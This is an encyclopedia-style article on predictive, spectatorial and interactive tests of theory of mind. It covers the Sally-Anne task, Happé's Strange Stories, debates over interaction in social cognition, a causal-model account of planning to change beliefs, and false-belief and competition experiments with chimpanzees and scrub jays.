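# Predictive, spectatorial and interactive tests of theory of mind

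## What predictive, spectatorial and interactive tests ask

Theory of mind is the capacity to understand what others do in terms of their beliefs, desires and other mental states. People use it when, for example, they see a man sprint after a bus with its doors shut and conclude that he wants to get on and thinks the driver will wait. The term comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes purposes and knowledge to humans. They called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour.

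Most tests of theory of mind make the test-taker a spectator. An experimenter tells a story or stages a scene, and the child, adult or language model says what a character thinks or will do. In a smaller group of experiments, the test-taker takes part in the events and must act on what a partner believes, or change it. Researchers disagree about how far results from spectatorial tests apply to interactive ones, and much of the disagreement is about what each test requires of the test-taker.

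### Sally, Anne and the marble

It is hard to test whether a child understands other people's beliefs, because most beliefs are true. A child who says that her father will look for the milk in the fridge may have considered what he believes, or may just know where the milk is. In a false-belief task, someone believes something that the test-taker knows is untrue, so an answer based on that person's belief differs from one based on reality. Wimmer and Perner devised such a task for young children in 1983, and Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it for children with autism in 1985. According to Bloom and German (2000), the simplified story became the standard one.

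Sally puts her marble in a basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble? The right answer is the basket. According to Leslie (1994), children can answer correctly at about age four.

Sally's belief is first-order because it is about the world, whereas a second-order belief is about somebody's belief. One addition to the same plot makes it a second-order test. In the version in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, which uses chocolate instead of a marble, the absent child passes the window and sees the move, but the child moving the chocolate does not notice. For Sally and Anne, the question becomes where Anne thinks Sally will look. The correct answer is "the basket", because Anne thinks Sally still believes the marble is there. The wrong answer, "the box", would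 be correct for two easier questions (where is the marble, and where will Sally look), so the error alone does not show which one the child answered. Byom and Mutlu (2013), in *Theory of mind*, place the first competence at this level between ages six and seven. The embedding can go further. Premack and Woodruff, who gave the example "Mary knows that John thinks he will win", estimated that people grow uncomfortable at about four steps.

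### Reporting, using and changing a belief

In the standard version, the test-taker says what Sally believes, or what Sally will do because of that belief. Bloom and German point out that this already requires a child to follow two characters through a narrative, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. But the child's task ends when she says "the basket", and her answer has no effect on Sally.

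In an interactive test, the test-taker takes part in the scene. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an "active helping" design in which a child can unlock one of two boxes for an adult who is struggling to open one. In our story, Sally would return and tug at the lid of her locked basket. If she didn't see Anne move the marble, she is presumably looking for it, and a good helper opens the box, where the marble is now. If she watched Anne move it and still tugs at the basket, she must want something else from it, and a good helper opens the basket. Sally behaves the same way in both cases, but the helpful action depends on where she believes the marble is.

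Competitive tests make a similar demand, except that the test-taker benefits if Sally fails. Suppose Sally and the test-taker both want the marble, Sally searches first, and the test-taker can either accept a small certain prize or gamble on the marble still being in the box after Sally's turn. The gamble is worth taking only if Sally did not see the marble being moved. In both helping and competing, the test-taker chooses an action based on what Sally believes, without having to say what that belief is.

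In both of these versions, the story gives Sally a false belief. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the test-taker to bring one about. The goal might be that the marble is in the box and Sally believes it is in the basket. One plan is to have Sally present while the marble goes into the basket, send her out, move the marble to the box, and keep her out. If the marble is moved before Sally leaves, she sees it happen and the plan fails.

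Slater and colleagues built simulated rooms in which the test-taker moves objects and directs characters in and out. The characters do nothing on their own except observe. Some goals are second-order, so the test-taker must make one character believe something about what another believes. Some goals involve giving a character a true belief. These also require some thought about minds, since Sally will not learn where the marble is unless she is there to see it, but they do not require hiding anything from her. The test-taker can therefore change a belief without deceiving anyone, as a teacher does.

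People can also change each other's beliefs through conversation, as in persuasion. In Moore and colleagues' game, a persuader knows everything about three policy proposals, and the target knows only part of it. The persuader has to get the target to choose a particular proposal by revealing some facts and withholding others. Which facts will work depends on what the target already knows and cares about. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) treat using a causal understanding of other people's minds to plan how to change what they think or do as a function of theory of mind in its own right.

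### What the test-taker does and where she stands

Critics of the Sally-Anne question often call it "predictive" and "spectatorial". It is both, but a test can be one without being the other. "Predictive" describes the test-taker's response, a forecast of what somebody will do, think or feel, while "spectatorial" describes her position outside the events, where she cannot affect them.

*An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind* (Happé, 1994) introduced the Strange Stories, which are spectatorial and mostly not predictive. There are 24 stories, two for each of twelve types such as lies, white lies, sarcasm and misunderstandings. In one, a boy meets a friend's enormous dog and tells her that she hasn't got a dog at all, she's got an elephant. The experimenter asks "Was it true, what X said?", which checks comprehension, and then "Why did X say that?" Answers to the second question are scored as right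 or wrong, and separately as mental or physical. "He's joking" and "the dog is big" both correctly explain the elephant remark, but only the first refers to a mental state. When a girl who has broken a vase blames the dog, the answer "she was just joking" refers to a mental state but is wrong.

One type, the double bluff, requires both a prediction and an explanation. A captured soldier knows that his captors expect him to lie about where his army's tanks are, so he tells them the truth. Happé asked where the captors will look and why the prisoner said what he did. The reader answers both questions as an onlooker.

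The opposite combination occurs in games. A player who must write down her opponent's next move before making her own is predicting, but she is also taking part in the interaction, and her opponent may be reacting to what she did last round. Crossing the two distinctions gives six cells.

| Response | Onlooker | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | "Where will Sally look?"; eye-movement tests | Forecasting an opponent's next move during a game |
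| Explain | Strange Stories | Saying, in the middle of a negotiation, why the other side made an odd offer |
| Act | Empty: anyone who can affect the events has stopped being an onlooker | Helping Sally or competing with her; giving her a false belief; persuasion |

Interactive tests, as defined here, belong in the bottom right-hand cell because the player takes part in the interaction and is scored on her moves. A test given during a game is still predictive if the experimenter scores only the player's forecasts. Researchers who study language models call the two scores literal theory of mind (predicting a partner's behaviour) and functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to that partner).

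Eye-movement tests are spectatorial, although looking can seem closer to acting than to answering a question. The viewer's gaze changes nothing in the scene, so the infant is as much an onlooker as the four-year-old who says "the basket". The tests require no speech, which makes them suitable for infants and apes. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the best-known case, Onishi and Baillargeon's study of 15-month-olds. The infants watched an actor search for a toy that had changed places in her absence. They looked longer when she searched where the toy really was than when she searched where she had left it, and the experimenters interpreted the longer look as surprise. Other designs measure where the viewer looks before the character has moved.

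Byom and Mutlu give some practical reasons to think that it matters whether a person observes a situation or takes part in it, even when the beliefs involved are the same. A reader of stories has plenty of time and never has to reply as if she were in the situation, so her score may overstate her everyday ability. They also note that a test with photographs may understate people's ability, because experimenters often show a face or a voice in isolation, whereas a real partner's words, face and actions all give the same clue at once.

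### A right answer without a belief

A test-taker can pass the standard task without attributing any belief to Sally. Sally last saw her marble in the basket, so someone who knows only that people look for things where they last saw them will correctly answer "the basket". Moore and colleagues make this objection, drawing on Ho and colleagues, who give the example of Harold, who wants lunch from a food truck. He saw the truck in the north lot this morning, but it has since driven to the south lot. His friend Grace might reason that he believes the truck is still in the north lot because he saw it there, and that this belief and his hunger will send him north. Or she might have noticed over the years that Harold always heads for wherever he last saw the truck. Either way, she correctly predicts that he will go north.

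A control in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble to the box does not distinguish reasoning about Sally's belief from applying the rule that she will look where she last saw the marble. Both give the correct answer, the box. To separate them, a test needs Sally to learn where the marble is by some means other than sight. If a friend tells her on her walk that the marble is now in the box, she will look there, although she last saw it in the basket.

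A child can answer even a second-order question correctly by using the last-seen rule. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* uses a well-known story in which two characters, A and B, see an ice-cream van in the park. Later each of them hears separately that it has moved to the church, and neither knows that the other has heard. The correct answer to where A thinks B will go for ice cream is the park, but a child who ignores A and applies the last-seen rule to B will also say the park. The same child will get it wrong when asked where B will actually go, since B knows the van is at the church. In the story with the window, a child using the rule will get the second-order question wrong, answering that Sally will go to the box when the correct answer is the basket. Whether a test can detect use of the rule therefore depends largely on which stories and questions a researcher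 combines.

Premack and Woodruff recognized a version of this problem from the start. They accepted that expectations rest on learned associations in highly familiar situations, but argued that theories take over in novel ones. Ho and colleagues make much the same point about Grace, who may know from experience how Harold reacts to an empty parking lot, but not how he would react to finding a gorilla there. The usual remedy is to test with novel situations, though it is hard to be sure how novel a story is to a given test-taker.

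Someone who takes part in the events can still rely on the last-seen rule. A competitor who expects Sally to go to the basket can make the right gamble whether she attributes a belief to Sally or only a habit. Moore and colleagues therefore describe the helping and competing tasks as interactive but not aimed at a causal understanding of mental states. The rule also works for the changing version, at least in its simplest form. Someone who knows the rule and wants Sally to look in the basket can make sure the basket is the last place she sees the marble. Persuasion is harder to reduce to one rule when targets differ in what they know and want, provided that no single argument works on all of them.

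### From one demand to another

This leaves the measurement question: if someone succeeds at one of these demands, does that license a conclusion about the others?

Some autistic people passed false-belief tasks but still had great difficulty in social life, and Happé's early experiment examined whether they had a theory of mind or had "hacked out" a strategy for the tests. Six autistic participants who failed the false-belief tasks correctly explained an average of 7.5 of 24 stories, against 21.4 for a comparison group with intellectual disabilities and similar verbal IQ. One participant explained 15 of the stories by saying that the speaker was having a joke. Participants who passed the false-belief tasks did better on the stories, so success at prediction was some guide to success at explanation. Yet all six who had passed even the second-order tasks attributed a wrong mental state at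 least once, and about three times on average, while none of the ten non-autistic adults did. One of the six said of the double-bluffing prisoner that "he just wanted to tell the truth". The groups were tiny, and Happé noted that the non-autistic adults were students, probably of higher IQ, so this difference deserves less weight than the large one between the participants who failed the false-belief tasks and their comparison group.

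The same children can perform differently on the same scenarios depending on which response is measured. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* compared where children looked, which of two boxes they moved a mat to, and what they said. Their looks and mat-moving fitted the character's belief more often than they showed the reverse pattern, but their spoken answers did not. However, 24 of the 47 children moved the mat to the full box whatever the character believed, so the result does not establish that the children's actions showed knowledge missing from their spoken answers. Language models can show the opposite gap. On *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated environments, several models scored substantially higher on questions about beliefs than on tasks that required them to act on those beliefs.

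A failure to act is harder to interpret than a failure to answer, though. Slater and colleagues observe that someone answering questions can take them one at a time, whereas someone acting must make every part of the goal hold at once. An agent could understand what Sally believes and still lose track of the marble. For each task, they therefore generated a story in which the goal comes true and asked the model about every belief and fact in it. The model thus had to report the same beliefs that the task required it to produce. If reporting were always easier, models should rarely fail the questions but pass the matching task.

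## Arguments that watching and taking part need different tests

Researchers give three different reasons for using interactive tests of theory of mind, and often conflate them. The argument from position is that people understand someone they are dealing with differently from someone they are only watching. The argument from function is that people use theory of mind to change what others think and do, so a test of prediction measures only part of what it is used for. The argument from representation is that people can predict behaviour from learned associations, but need to know what causes behaviour to plan how to change it.

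A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the other two. For example, a forger who plants a letter for a stranger to find is trying to change the stranger's beliefs without interacting with him, while a dancer who follows her partner's lead interacts with him without trying to change his mind about anything. The arguments also call for different tests, so the choice of tests depends on which arguments hold up to criticism.

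### Position: dealing with people and watching them

Hutto (2004), in *The limits of spectatorial folk psychology*, objected to an assumption he found almost everywhere in the field, that people normally stand back from one another and ascribe beliefs and desires in order to predict, explain and control behaviour. He thought they need to do this only when somebody acts in an unfamiliar way. Gallagher (2001), in *The practice of mind*, argued that people usually rely instead on primary intersubjectivity, a set of bodily skills such as following a gaze, detecting an emotion and recognising what a movement is for. Infants have these skills early, and Gallagher opposed the view that they are only a first step towards theory of mind. In *Inference or interaction* (2008), he argued that adults still use them as their ordinary way of understanding people. Reddy and Morris (2009), in *Participants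 don't need theories*, went further, arguing that both ordinary people and psychologists have to take part in order to know other minds.

If this is right, a child who answers a question about Sally is showing a different ability from the one she uses with her friends. Schilbach, Timmermans and colleagues built a research programme on that idea in *Toward a second-person neuroscience* (2013). They compare the standard experiment to watching someone through a one-way mirror, where the observer works out what the person thinks and the person neither notices nor reacts. They claim that understanding someone is different when we are emotionally engaged with them and, separately, that it is different when we are interacting with them. A film can move its audience without any interaction, and someone hurriedly buying a bus ticket interacts without much feeling. An experimenter who compares a live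 partner with a character in a story therefore changes at least two things at once.

*On the relationship of online and offline social cognition* (Schilbach, 2014) proposed a control that isolates the interaction. The experimenter records a partner's gaze movements during a live task, then replays the recording to a second group of participants doing the same task. Both groups see the same thing, but the partner responds only to the first. *An Active-Inference Approach to Second-Person Neuroscience* (Lehmann, Bolis and colleagues, 2023) cites brain-imaging differences between live and observed partners, and adds that researchers do not yet have a good understanding of what causes them.

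Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, reply that the critics are attacking a view nobody holds. The two main accounts of theory of mind are theory theory, in which people apply general knowledge about how minds work, and simulation theory, in which they use their own minds as a model of someone else's. Neither implies that people are mainly spectators. Overgaard and Michael also doubt that people have one normal stance towards others. People watch reality television, talk about absent friends, and on a first date talk while watching for signs of boredom. The date is a good counterexample to Hutto and Gallagher because both people care a great deal about what the other is thinking, even though nothing has gone wrong or become puzzling.

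This objection addresses a claim about theories and leaves much of the complaint about tests unanswered. Overgaard and Michael think it reasonable to say that the classic false-belief task puts children in an unnatural position, and they accept that young children do better in versions that involve them. But they point out that most children of five or over pass as onlookers, so understanding someone cannot require interacting with them at that moment. Taking part can even make understanding harder. In a heated discussion, a bystander may notice that one person is sad when the person they are arguing with does not. Overgaard and Michael cite a study in which people recognised joy and anger more readily in a face that was looking at them, but fear and sadness more readily in a face that was looking away. If taking part can help or hinder depending on what there is to notice, a score in one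 role is a poor guide to a score in the other, whichever theory is correct.

### Whether watching and taking part share a mechanism

Gallagher and Hutto also claim that fast bodily skills guide interaction, while ascribing beliefs is a slow, conscious process suited to an onlooker. Schönherr (2016), in *What's so Special About Interaction in Social Cognition?*, tests this claim against two experiments with infants. In one, 18-month-olds actively help an adult, while in the other, by Onishi and Baillargeon, 15-month-olds only watch. Both groups respond differently depending on whether the adult saw the object move.

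The infants who only watch are a problem for the proposed division. They are too young to reason consciously about beliefs, so the slow process cannot explain their looking. Perhaps the fast skills explain it, but then those skills also work for onlookers. Or perhaps infants ascribe beliefs quickly and unconsciously, but then people could do the same during an interaction. Either way, the difference between the two mechanisms does not match the difference between watching and taking part. This argument depends on the infant results being sound, but not on which explanation of them is correct.

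Schönherr adds that onlookers can often draw the same inferences as participants. Two people lifting a stroller onto a bus can each assume that the other has the same goal. A passer-by who knows what one of them is trying to do can work out the other's goal just as easily. Schönherr accepts that the lifters will probably pay closer attention and care more about the answer, and he leaves open Schilbach's claims about attention, motivation and reward. Schilbach suggested in 2014 that people may reuse brain networks developed through interaction when they later observe others. Both therefore expect observation and interaction to share some machinery, with some differences in how people use it.

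De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher defended a much bolder claim in 2010, that an interaction can itself do cognitive work that would otherwise need a mechanism in somebody's head. Their main evidence was an experiment by Auvray and colleagues. Two blindfolded players each move a marker along a line and feel a tap on the finger whenever it touches the other player's marker, a "shadow" that copies the other player's movements at a fixed distance, or a stationary object. The tap feels the same in all three cases. The players have to click when they think they have touched the other player's marker, and they do well, with 65.9 per cent of clicks falling on the other player and 23 per cent on the shadow.

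But a player who touches the shadow is just as likely to click as one who touches the real marker. The real marker gets more clicks because players touch it more often. Players tend to turn back when they feel a tap, so two who touch keep crossing each other, whereas the shadow keeps moving because its owner has felt nothing. Schönherr concludes that the players' strategies and the taps they receive fully account for the result. Overgaard and Michael draw a comparison with electric shocks that keep the players close together. The shocks would also raise the number of correct clicks, but nobody would call them part of the players' thinking.

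The experiment is weak evidence that interaction replaces individual understanding, but it does show a problem with interactive tests. Neither player could tell a partner from a shadow, yet both scored well because of what the other was doing. Since an interactive score depends partly on how the pair interact, an experimenter who wants to learn about one player has to control or vary the partner.

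Bohl and van den Bos (2012) propose a compromise in *Toward an integrative account of social cognition*. They distinguish Type 1 processes, which are fast, efficient and inflexible, from Type 2 processes, which are slower, more laborious and more flexible. They think that Gallagher and his allies mostly describe the first type and that traditional theory-of-mind research mostly describes the second. Traditional accounts can explain how someone recognises another person's anger, for instance, but not why she then becomes afraid, although she also learns something about the situation from her fear. Interaction-based accounts fit smooth, friendly exchanges best and explain less about competition, conflict, misunderstandings and thoughts that people keep to themselves.

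Bohl and van den Bos expect both types of process to be at work in most real encounters. This weakens the argument from position but doesn't remove it. On their view, participants and onlookers don't use separate mechanisms, but answering a question about a story at leisure may still involve a different mixture of processes from a conversation in which a reply is due within a second. Experimenters can study the effect of time pressure separately from that of taking part, because they can put onlookers under time pressure too.

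### Function: predicting minds and changing them

Ho and colleagues argue that people use theory of mind to influence others as well as to predict what they will do. People use what they know about minds to teach, to cheer someone up, to make a good impression or to phrase an unwelcome opinion kindly. They note that nearly every classic paper on the subject describes theory of mind as a way of predicting what people will do. They compare this to treating a theory of cooking, which a cook also uses to make dinner, as a way of guessing what will come out of the kitchen.

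Planning takes more work than prediction. Grace can predict what Harold will probably do by reasoning from what she knows about him. To plan, she usually has to find a way to bring about something that would otherwise be unlikely. She must think of possible actions, work out the result of each, keep the results in mind and compare them. If she wants Harold to find the food truck in the south lot, she could email him, show him a photograph of the truck, pay him to go there or tell him that the north lot has become dangerous. She cannot consider every option, so she also needs a way to think of good ones early and drop bad ones.

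The philosophical objections to the argument from position mostly don't apply to this one. Schönherr argues that watching and taking part draw on the same mechanism, and Ho and colleagues similarly assume that a single model of the mind serves for both prediction and planning. They also don't deny that participants predict. Schönherr gives the example of two people who meet in a hallway and each step to the right. Each has to expect the other to do so, even if a social convention makes the prediction easy and neither thinks about the other's beliefs.

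The arguments from position and function, however, support different kinds of interactive test. Gallagher emphasizes that taking part is quick, bodily and mostly free of reasoning about beliefs. Ho and colleagues are interested in laborious cases, in which people respond slowly and do worse if they have something else to think about. Having two people follow each other's gaze would test Gallagher's idea well but involve hardly any planning. A persuasion game played through typed messages, like the one Moore and colleagues designed, involves a lot of planning but no faces, voices or gestures. Although both tests are interactive, a good score on one is weak evidence of ability on the other.

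It is also unclear how often people plan in this sense. Bohl and van den Bos think that some social behaviour does not involve ascribing mental states at all, and Ho and colleagues agree that much of what people do to influence each other is habit. People say "good morning", for example, without first working out the listener's beliefs. Ho and colleagues expect planning when a goal is new or circumstances have changed, such as when someone has to repair a breach of trust. A planning test may therefore measure something that people do fairly rarely, on occasions that matter to them.

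### Representation: what causes an action and what goes with it

The argument from representation is that a person can predict behaviour well without knowing its causes, but cannot plan how to change it without that knowledge. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with the doors of Harold's office.

Suppose Grace has kept track of Harold for 100 lunchtimes. On 50 of them he believed that the food truck was in the south lot, on the other 50 he believed it was in the north lot, and he always walked to the lot where he believed it was. He usually left by the door nearer to that lot. He took the south door on 45 of the 50 "south" days and on 5 of the 50 "north" days. Grace saw which door he took and where he went, but not what he believed. Of the 50 times he took the south door, he went to the south lot 45 times:

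P(south lot | south door) = 45/50 = 0.9

The vertical bar means "given that Grace observes". Two models fit her records equally well. In the door model, the door Harold takes usually determines which lot he goes to. In the belief model, his belief determines both the door and the lot, and the door has no influence on the lot. Both models give a probability of 0.9 that he goes to the south lot after leaving by the south door, and 0.1 after leaving by the north door. However long Grace watches the doors and lots, she cannot tell which model is correct.

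Today the truck is in the south lot, and Grace wants Harold to find it. She doesn't know what he believes, and on past form he is as likely to believe one thing as the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(x) for the case in which somebody makes x happen instead of merely observing it. If Grace gets Harold to use the south door, the door model gives

P(south lot | do(south door)) = 0.9

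but the belief model gives 0.5. Sending him through a different door does not change his belief, and if he thinks the truck is in the north lot he will walk out of the south door and turn north. The intervention that works in the belief model is one on the belief itself:

P(south lot | do(belief = south)) = 1

Grace cannot set Harold's belief directly, so she has to choose a message. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that he will look out of the south window if she tells him to, and that he will see the truck if he looks. In the belief model, he then goes to the south lot with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9. In the door model, looking out of a window doesn't affect which door he takes, so the probability stays at 0.5.

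| Probability that Harold goes to the south lot | Door model | Belief model |
|---|---|---|
| Grace sees him leave by the south door | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Grace tells him to use the south door, and he does | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Grace tells him to look out of the south window | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Planning is a search through the possible messages for the one with the best expected result. If U(a) is the value to Grace of Harold's doing a, the expected result of a message m is

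V(m) = Σ P(a | do(m)) × U(a)

with the sum taken over everything he might do. Grace chooses the message with the highest V, after subtracting any cost of sending it. Here U is 1 if Harold goes to the south lot and 0 otherwise, so V is just the probability in the table. With the door model she tells him to use the south door, and with the belief model she tells him to look out of the window. A pure record of correlations would not favour either message. Grace gets the bad advice only if she treats the correlation between doors and lots as a cause.

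In the belief model she can work out the effect of a message in two steps, from the message to Harold's belief b, and from that belief and his desire d to his action:

P(a | do(m)) = Σ P(b | do(m)) × P(a | b, d)

This time the sum is over the beliefs he might have, and the formula assumes that the message leaves his desire unchanged. Desire matters in a harder version, in which Grace must get Harold to the truck without revealing its location to their officemate Luke. Ho and colleagues suggest that she tell a white lie, that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he goes, and he finds the truck there. Grace's records don't connect T-shirts with Lebanese food, so she would be unlikely to think of this plan from past lunchtimes alone, but she can reach it by combining a belief with a desire.

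### Telling a causal model from a habit

A successful intervention does not prove that someone has a causal model. If Grace had tried both messages on many previous days, she would know that the one about the window works and the one about the door does not, without needing to know why. Ho and colleagues call this habit, which means repeating whatever has worked before without predicting what it will lead to. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may come to use it more often without thinking about his mind. Ho and colleagues, who argue for different tests, raise this possibility themselves, and their review leaves open how an experimenter could tell whether a successful intervention came from theory of mind or habit. This is the most serious objection to treating interactive tests as evidence of causal understanding.

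An experimenter can use unfamiliar situations or look for a pattern of choices that a causal model predicts. *How to Change a Mind* (Wu, Schulz and Saxe, 2024) takes the second approach. If an action requires both a belief and a desire, causing it means ensuring that both are present, but removing either one prevents it. To get Anne to go to the post office, someone must make sure that she believes it is open and that she has something to send. To stop her, they need only tell her it is closed or post her parcel for her.

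Wu and colleagues showed people cartoon animals that liked one snack and loved another. The aim was either to start an action, by getting an animal to go to a place, or to stop one, by getting it to leave. One adviser always said this would take two changes, one to the animal's belief and one to its desire, and another always said one change was enough. The 80 adults chose two changes in 89 per cent of cases when the aim was to start an action and in 53 per cent when it was to stop one. For children aged eight to ten, the figures were 94 and 63 per cent. Children aged five to seven chose two changes about equally often for both aims (78 and 74 per cent), although most children of that age can pass a false-belief task.

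Perhaps the younger children understood the causes but had trouble comparing two plans. Wu and colleagues therefore asked another 42 children aged five to seven only whether a single plan would work. These children expected changing only a belief or only a desire to be better at stopping an action than at starting one. But they did not expect changing both to be better at starting an action than changing just one, so their difficulty was apparently not just in comparing plans.

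One weakness of the cartoons as a test of reasoning about beliefs is that the animals always knew where the snacks were. Someone who knows only that animals go to the best snack available could give all the right answers without thinking about beliefs. The results are good evidence that older children and adults understand that an action can have two necessary conditions, but weaker evidence that they think of one of those conditions as a belief. A cartoon in which the animal has a false belief about the snacks would be a better test.

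The participants in these experiments were also all onlookers, who judged plans for a cartoon animal and never dealt with a partner. The argument from representation therefore supports asking about interventions as well as observations, but not making the test-taker a participant. An experimenter could ask Grace's question about Harold, the door and the window in a written story, and the answer would distinguish the two models in the table.

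### Separate tests for a shared mechanism

Even if Schönherr is right that people use the same mechanism whether they watch or take part, a separate test of planning would still be necessary, because planning uses the mechanism many times and prediction may use it only once. For example, a persuader who knows ten facts and can reveal or withhold each of them has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible selections. Someone predicting a listener's reaction to one selection has one case to work out, while the persuader has to find a good selection among all 1,024. She might predict every reaction correctly when asked and still never think of the selection that would have worked, and a prediction test would not detect this failure.

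A participant has more possibilities to consider than an onlooker. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a participant's partner observes her actions, so she has to consider how he will interpret each possible move and what he will do next. With three possible messages and three possible replies, one exchange can go nine ways, and three exchanges can go 729 ways. An onlooker who forecasts each reply as the conversation unfolds only has to follow the path the speakers actually take.

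An experimenter can separate the demands of predicting, planning and taking part by giving three groups different tasks involving the same partner with the same beliefs. One group predicts what the partner will do after a given message, another chooses the best message on paper, and the third sends messages to the partner and deals with the replies. A difference in performance between the first two groups would point to the extra work of planning. A difference between the last two would point to something about taking part, such as time pressure, emotional engagement or the need to adjust as the partner responds.

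## Experiments with apes and birds

Premack and Woodruff tested one chimpanzee, a fourteen-year-old called Sarah. She watched short videotapes of a man in a cage who could not reach some bananas because, for example, they hung from the ceiling or lay outside the bars. Her trainer froze each tape near the end, gave her two photographs and left the room. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah put her choice beside the television and rang a bell to call the trainer back. She chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes came on one problem, in which the man had to clear heavy cement blocks from a box. In later tapes, which did not involve food, she matched a key to a person locked in a cage, and a burning roll of paper to a person shivering beside a heater that had gone out.

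Sarah was an onlooker, since nothing she chose could help the man on the tape, but it is less clear that she was predicting anything. Premack and Woodruff pointed out that the photograph she chose might show what the man would do, what he should do or what she would like to see him do. They filmed the banana problems again with a man she seemed to dislike, whom they called Bill, and added photographs of things going wrong. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith, her favourite trainer, but only twice out of eight for Bill. One of her favourite alternatives showed Bill on the floor with cement blocks strewn over him.

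Whether Sarah was predicting or wishing, she needed only to recognise what the man wanted. Nobody on the tapes had a false belief. Savage-Rumbaugh, Rumbaugh and Boysen (1978), who worked with other chimpanzees, argued that an ape could solve such problems by simple association, for instance by matching a key with a lock.

### Begging and competing

In *What young chimpanzees know about seeing*, Povinelli and Eddy (1996) gave juvenile chimpanzees an interactive test. The chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. The test was interactive because a begging gesture works only if somebody sees it. The chimpanzees chose well when one person faced them and the other had her back turned. But when one person had a bucket over his head, they begged from him as readily as from the person who could see them. They failed all but the easiest version of the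 test, so taking part was evidently not enough to bring out an understanding of seeing, if they had one.

Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, suspected that chimpanzees had done poorly in earlier tests because of the kind of interaction involved. ("Conspecifics" are members of the same species.) Chimpanzees compete for food that one animal can keep to itself, and few of them ever meet anyone who points it out to them. The experimenters therefore put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. The dominant took almost everything it could see and reach. Sometimes a small barrier hid one piece from the dominant but not from the subordinate, and subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the one both could see. Subordinates had a small head start and had to choose before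 the dominant came in, so they were not just avoiding the food it was heading for.

Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, then varied what the dominant had seen earlier. They now used one piece of fruit, placed behind one of two barriers so that the dominant could never see it at the moment of choice. In some trials the dominant had watched the experimenter put it there, and in others its door had been shut. In a third condition, the dominant saw the fruit go behind one barrier but missed its move to the other, and in a matching control it watched the move as well. Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with dominants. In both comparisons, eight of the nine got more fruit when the dominant had not seen where it ended up, and the ninth did equally well either way. When the dominant knew where the fruit was, some subordinates stayed in their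 own cage for the full 30 seconds and stared at the closed door opposite.

The subordinates also kept track of which dominant had seen the fruit being hidden. In a second experiment, one dominant watched the fruit being hidden, and the experimenters sometimes replaced that dominant with another that had not watched. Subordinates got more fruit when competing against the replacement.

A third experiment failed. The dominant saw the experimenter hide only one of two pieces of food, but subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues mostly blamed the dominants, many of whom had started following the subordinate to whichever barrier it approached, so what they had seen made no difference. That explanation is plausible, but Hare and colleagues thought of it after seeing the result, and they allowed that two pieces may be too much for a chimpanzee to keep track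 of.

Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) could not replicate the original finding about what a dominant chimpanzee can see. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, reply that the testing area was too small and that this changed the competition. They cite Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2007), who replicated the finding with new chimpanzees and the original spacing.

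The begging and competition experiments differed in partner as well as motive, because the apes begged from humans and competed with other chimpanzees. But Hare et al. (2006) found that chimpanzees also hide their approach to food from a human competitor, so a human partner is not the obstacle. Dogs provide some indirect evidence that motive matters. They have a long history of cooperating with people and are much better than chimpanzees at finding hidden food when a human tries to show them where it is.

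### The evil eye

Sceptics offer a simpler explanation for the competition results, which is that a subordinate may avoid any food it has seen a dominant look at. Kaminski and colleagues call this the evil eye hypothesis. The crudest version is wrong, because subordinates went for fruit that the dominant had looked at before the experimenter moved it. But the results still fit a subtler rule, that a subordinate leaves food alone if a dominant has looked at it in its present place. This is a behaviour rule, meaning that an animal could follow it by attending to what others visibly do, without attributing any mental state to them.

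To test the rule, Kaminski and colleagues designed a game in which two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three cups. The experimenter put food in two of the cups. One chimpanzee, the subject, saw both pieces go in, but the other, its competitor, saw only one. If the competitor chooses first, out of the subject's sight, it has probably taken the piece it knew about, so the subject should go for the other. If the subject chooses first, both pieces are still there, so it has no such reason to avoid either. In both cases, a subject following the rule would avoid the piece the competitor had seen.

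Excluding choices of the empty cup, the ten chimpanzees took the piece the competitor had not seen 59 per cent of the time when they chose second and 50 per cent when they chose first. The evil eye rule cannot explain that difference, but it is small. On the same measure, six-year-old children took the unseen piece about 76 per cent of the time when they chose second.

Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object to behaviour-rule explanations more generally. They argue that critics tend to devise a new rule for each experiment and rarely have evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it. This is a good reason to find such rules less likely as the experiments accumulate, but it doesn't rule out any particular one.

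### Jays and ravens

Western scrub jays hide food and steal what other jays have hidden, so a jay that stores food in view of another risks losing it. In *Food-caching western scrub-jays keep track of who was watching when*, Dally, Emery and Clayton (2006) had jays hide food in one tray while one bird watched and in a second tray while a different bird watched. Each jay could later recover its food with one of the two watchers present, and it mostly re-hid the items that this watcher had seen it store. The experimenters found no evidence that the watcher's behaviour prompted the re-hiding.

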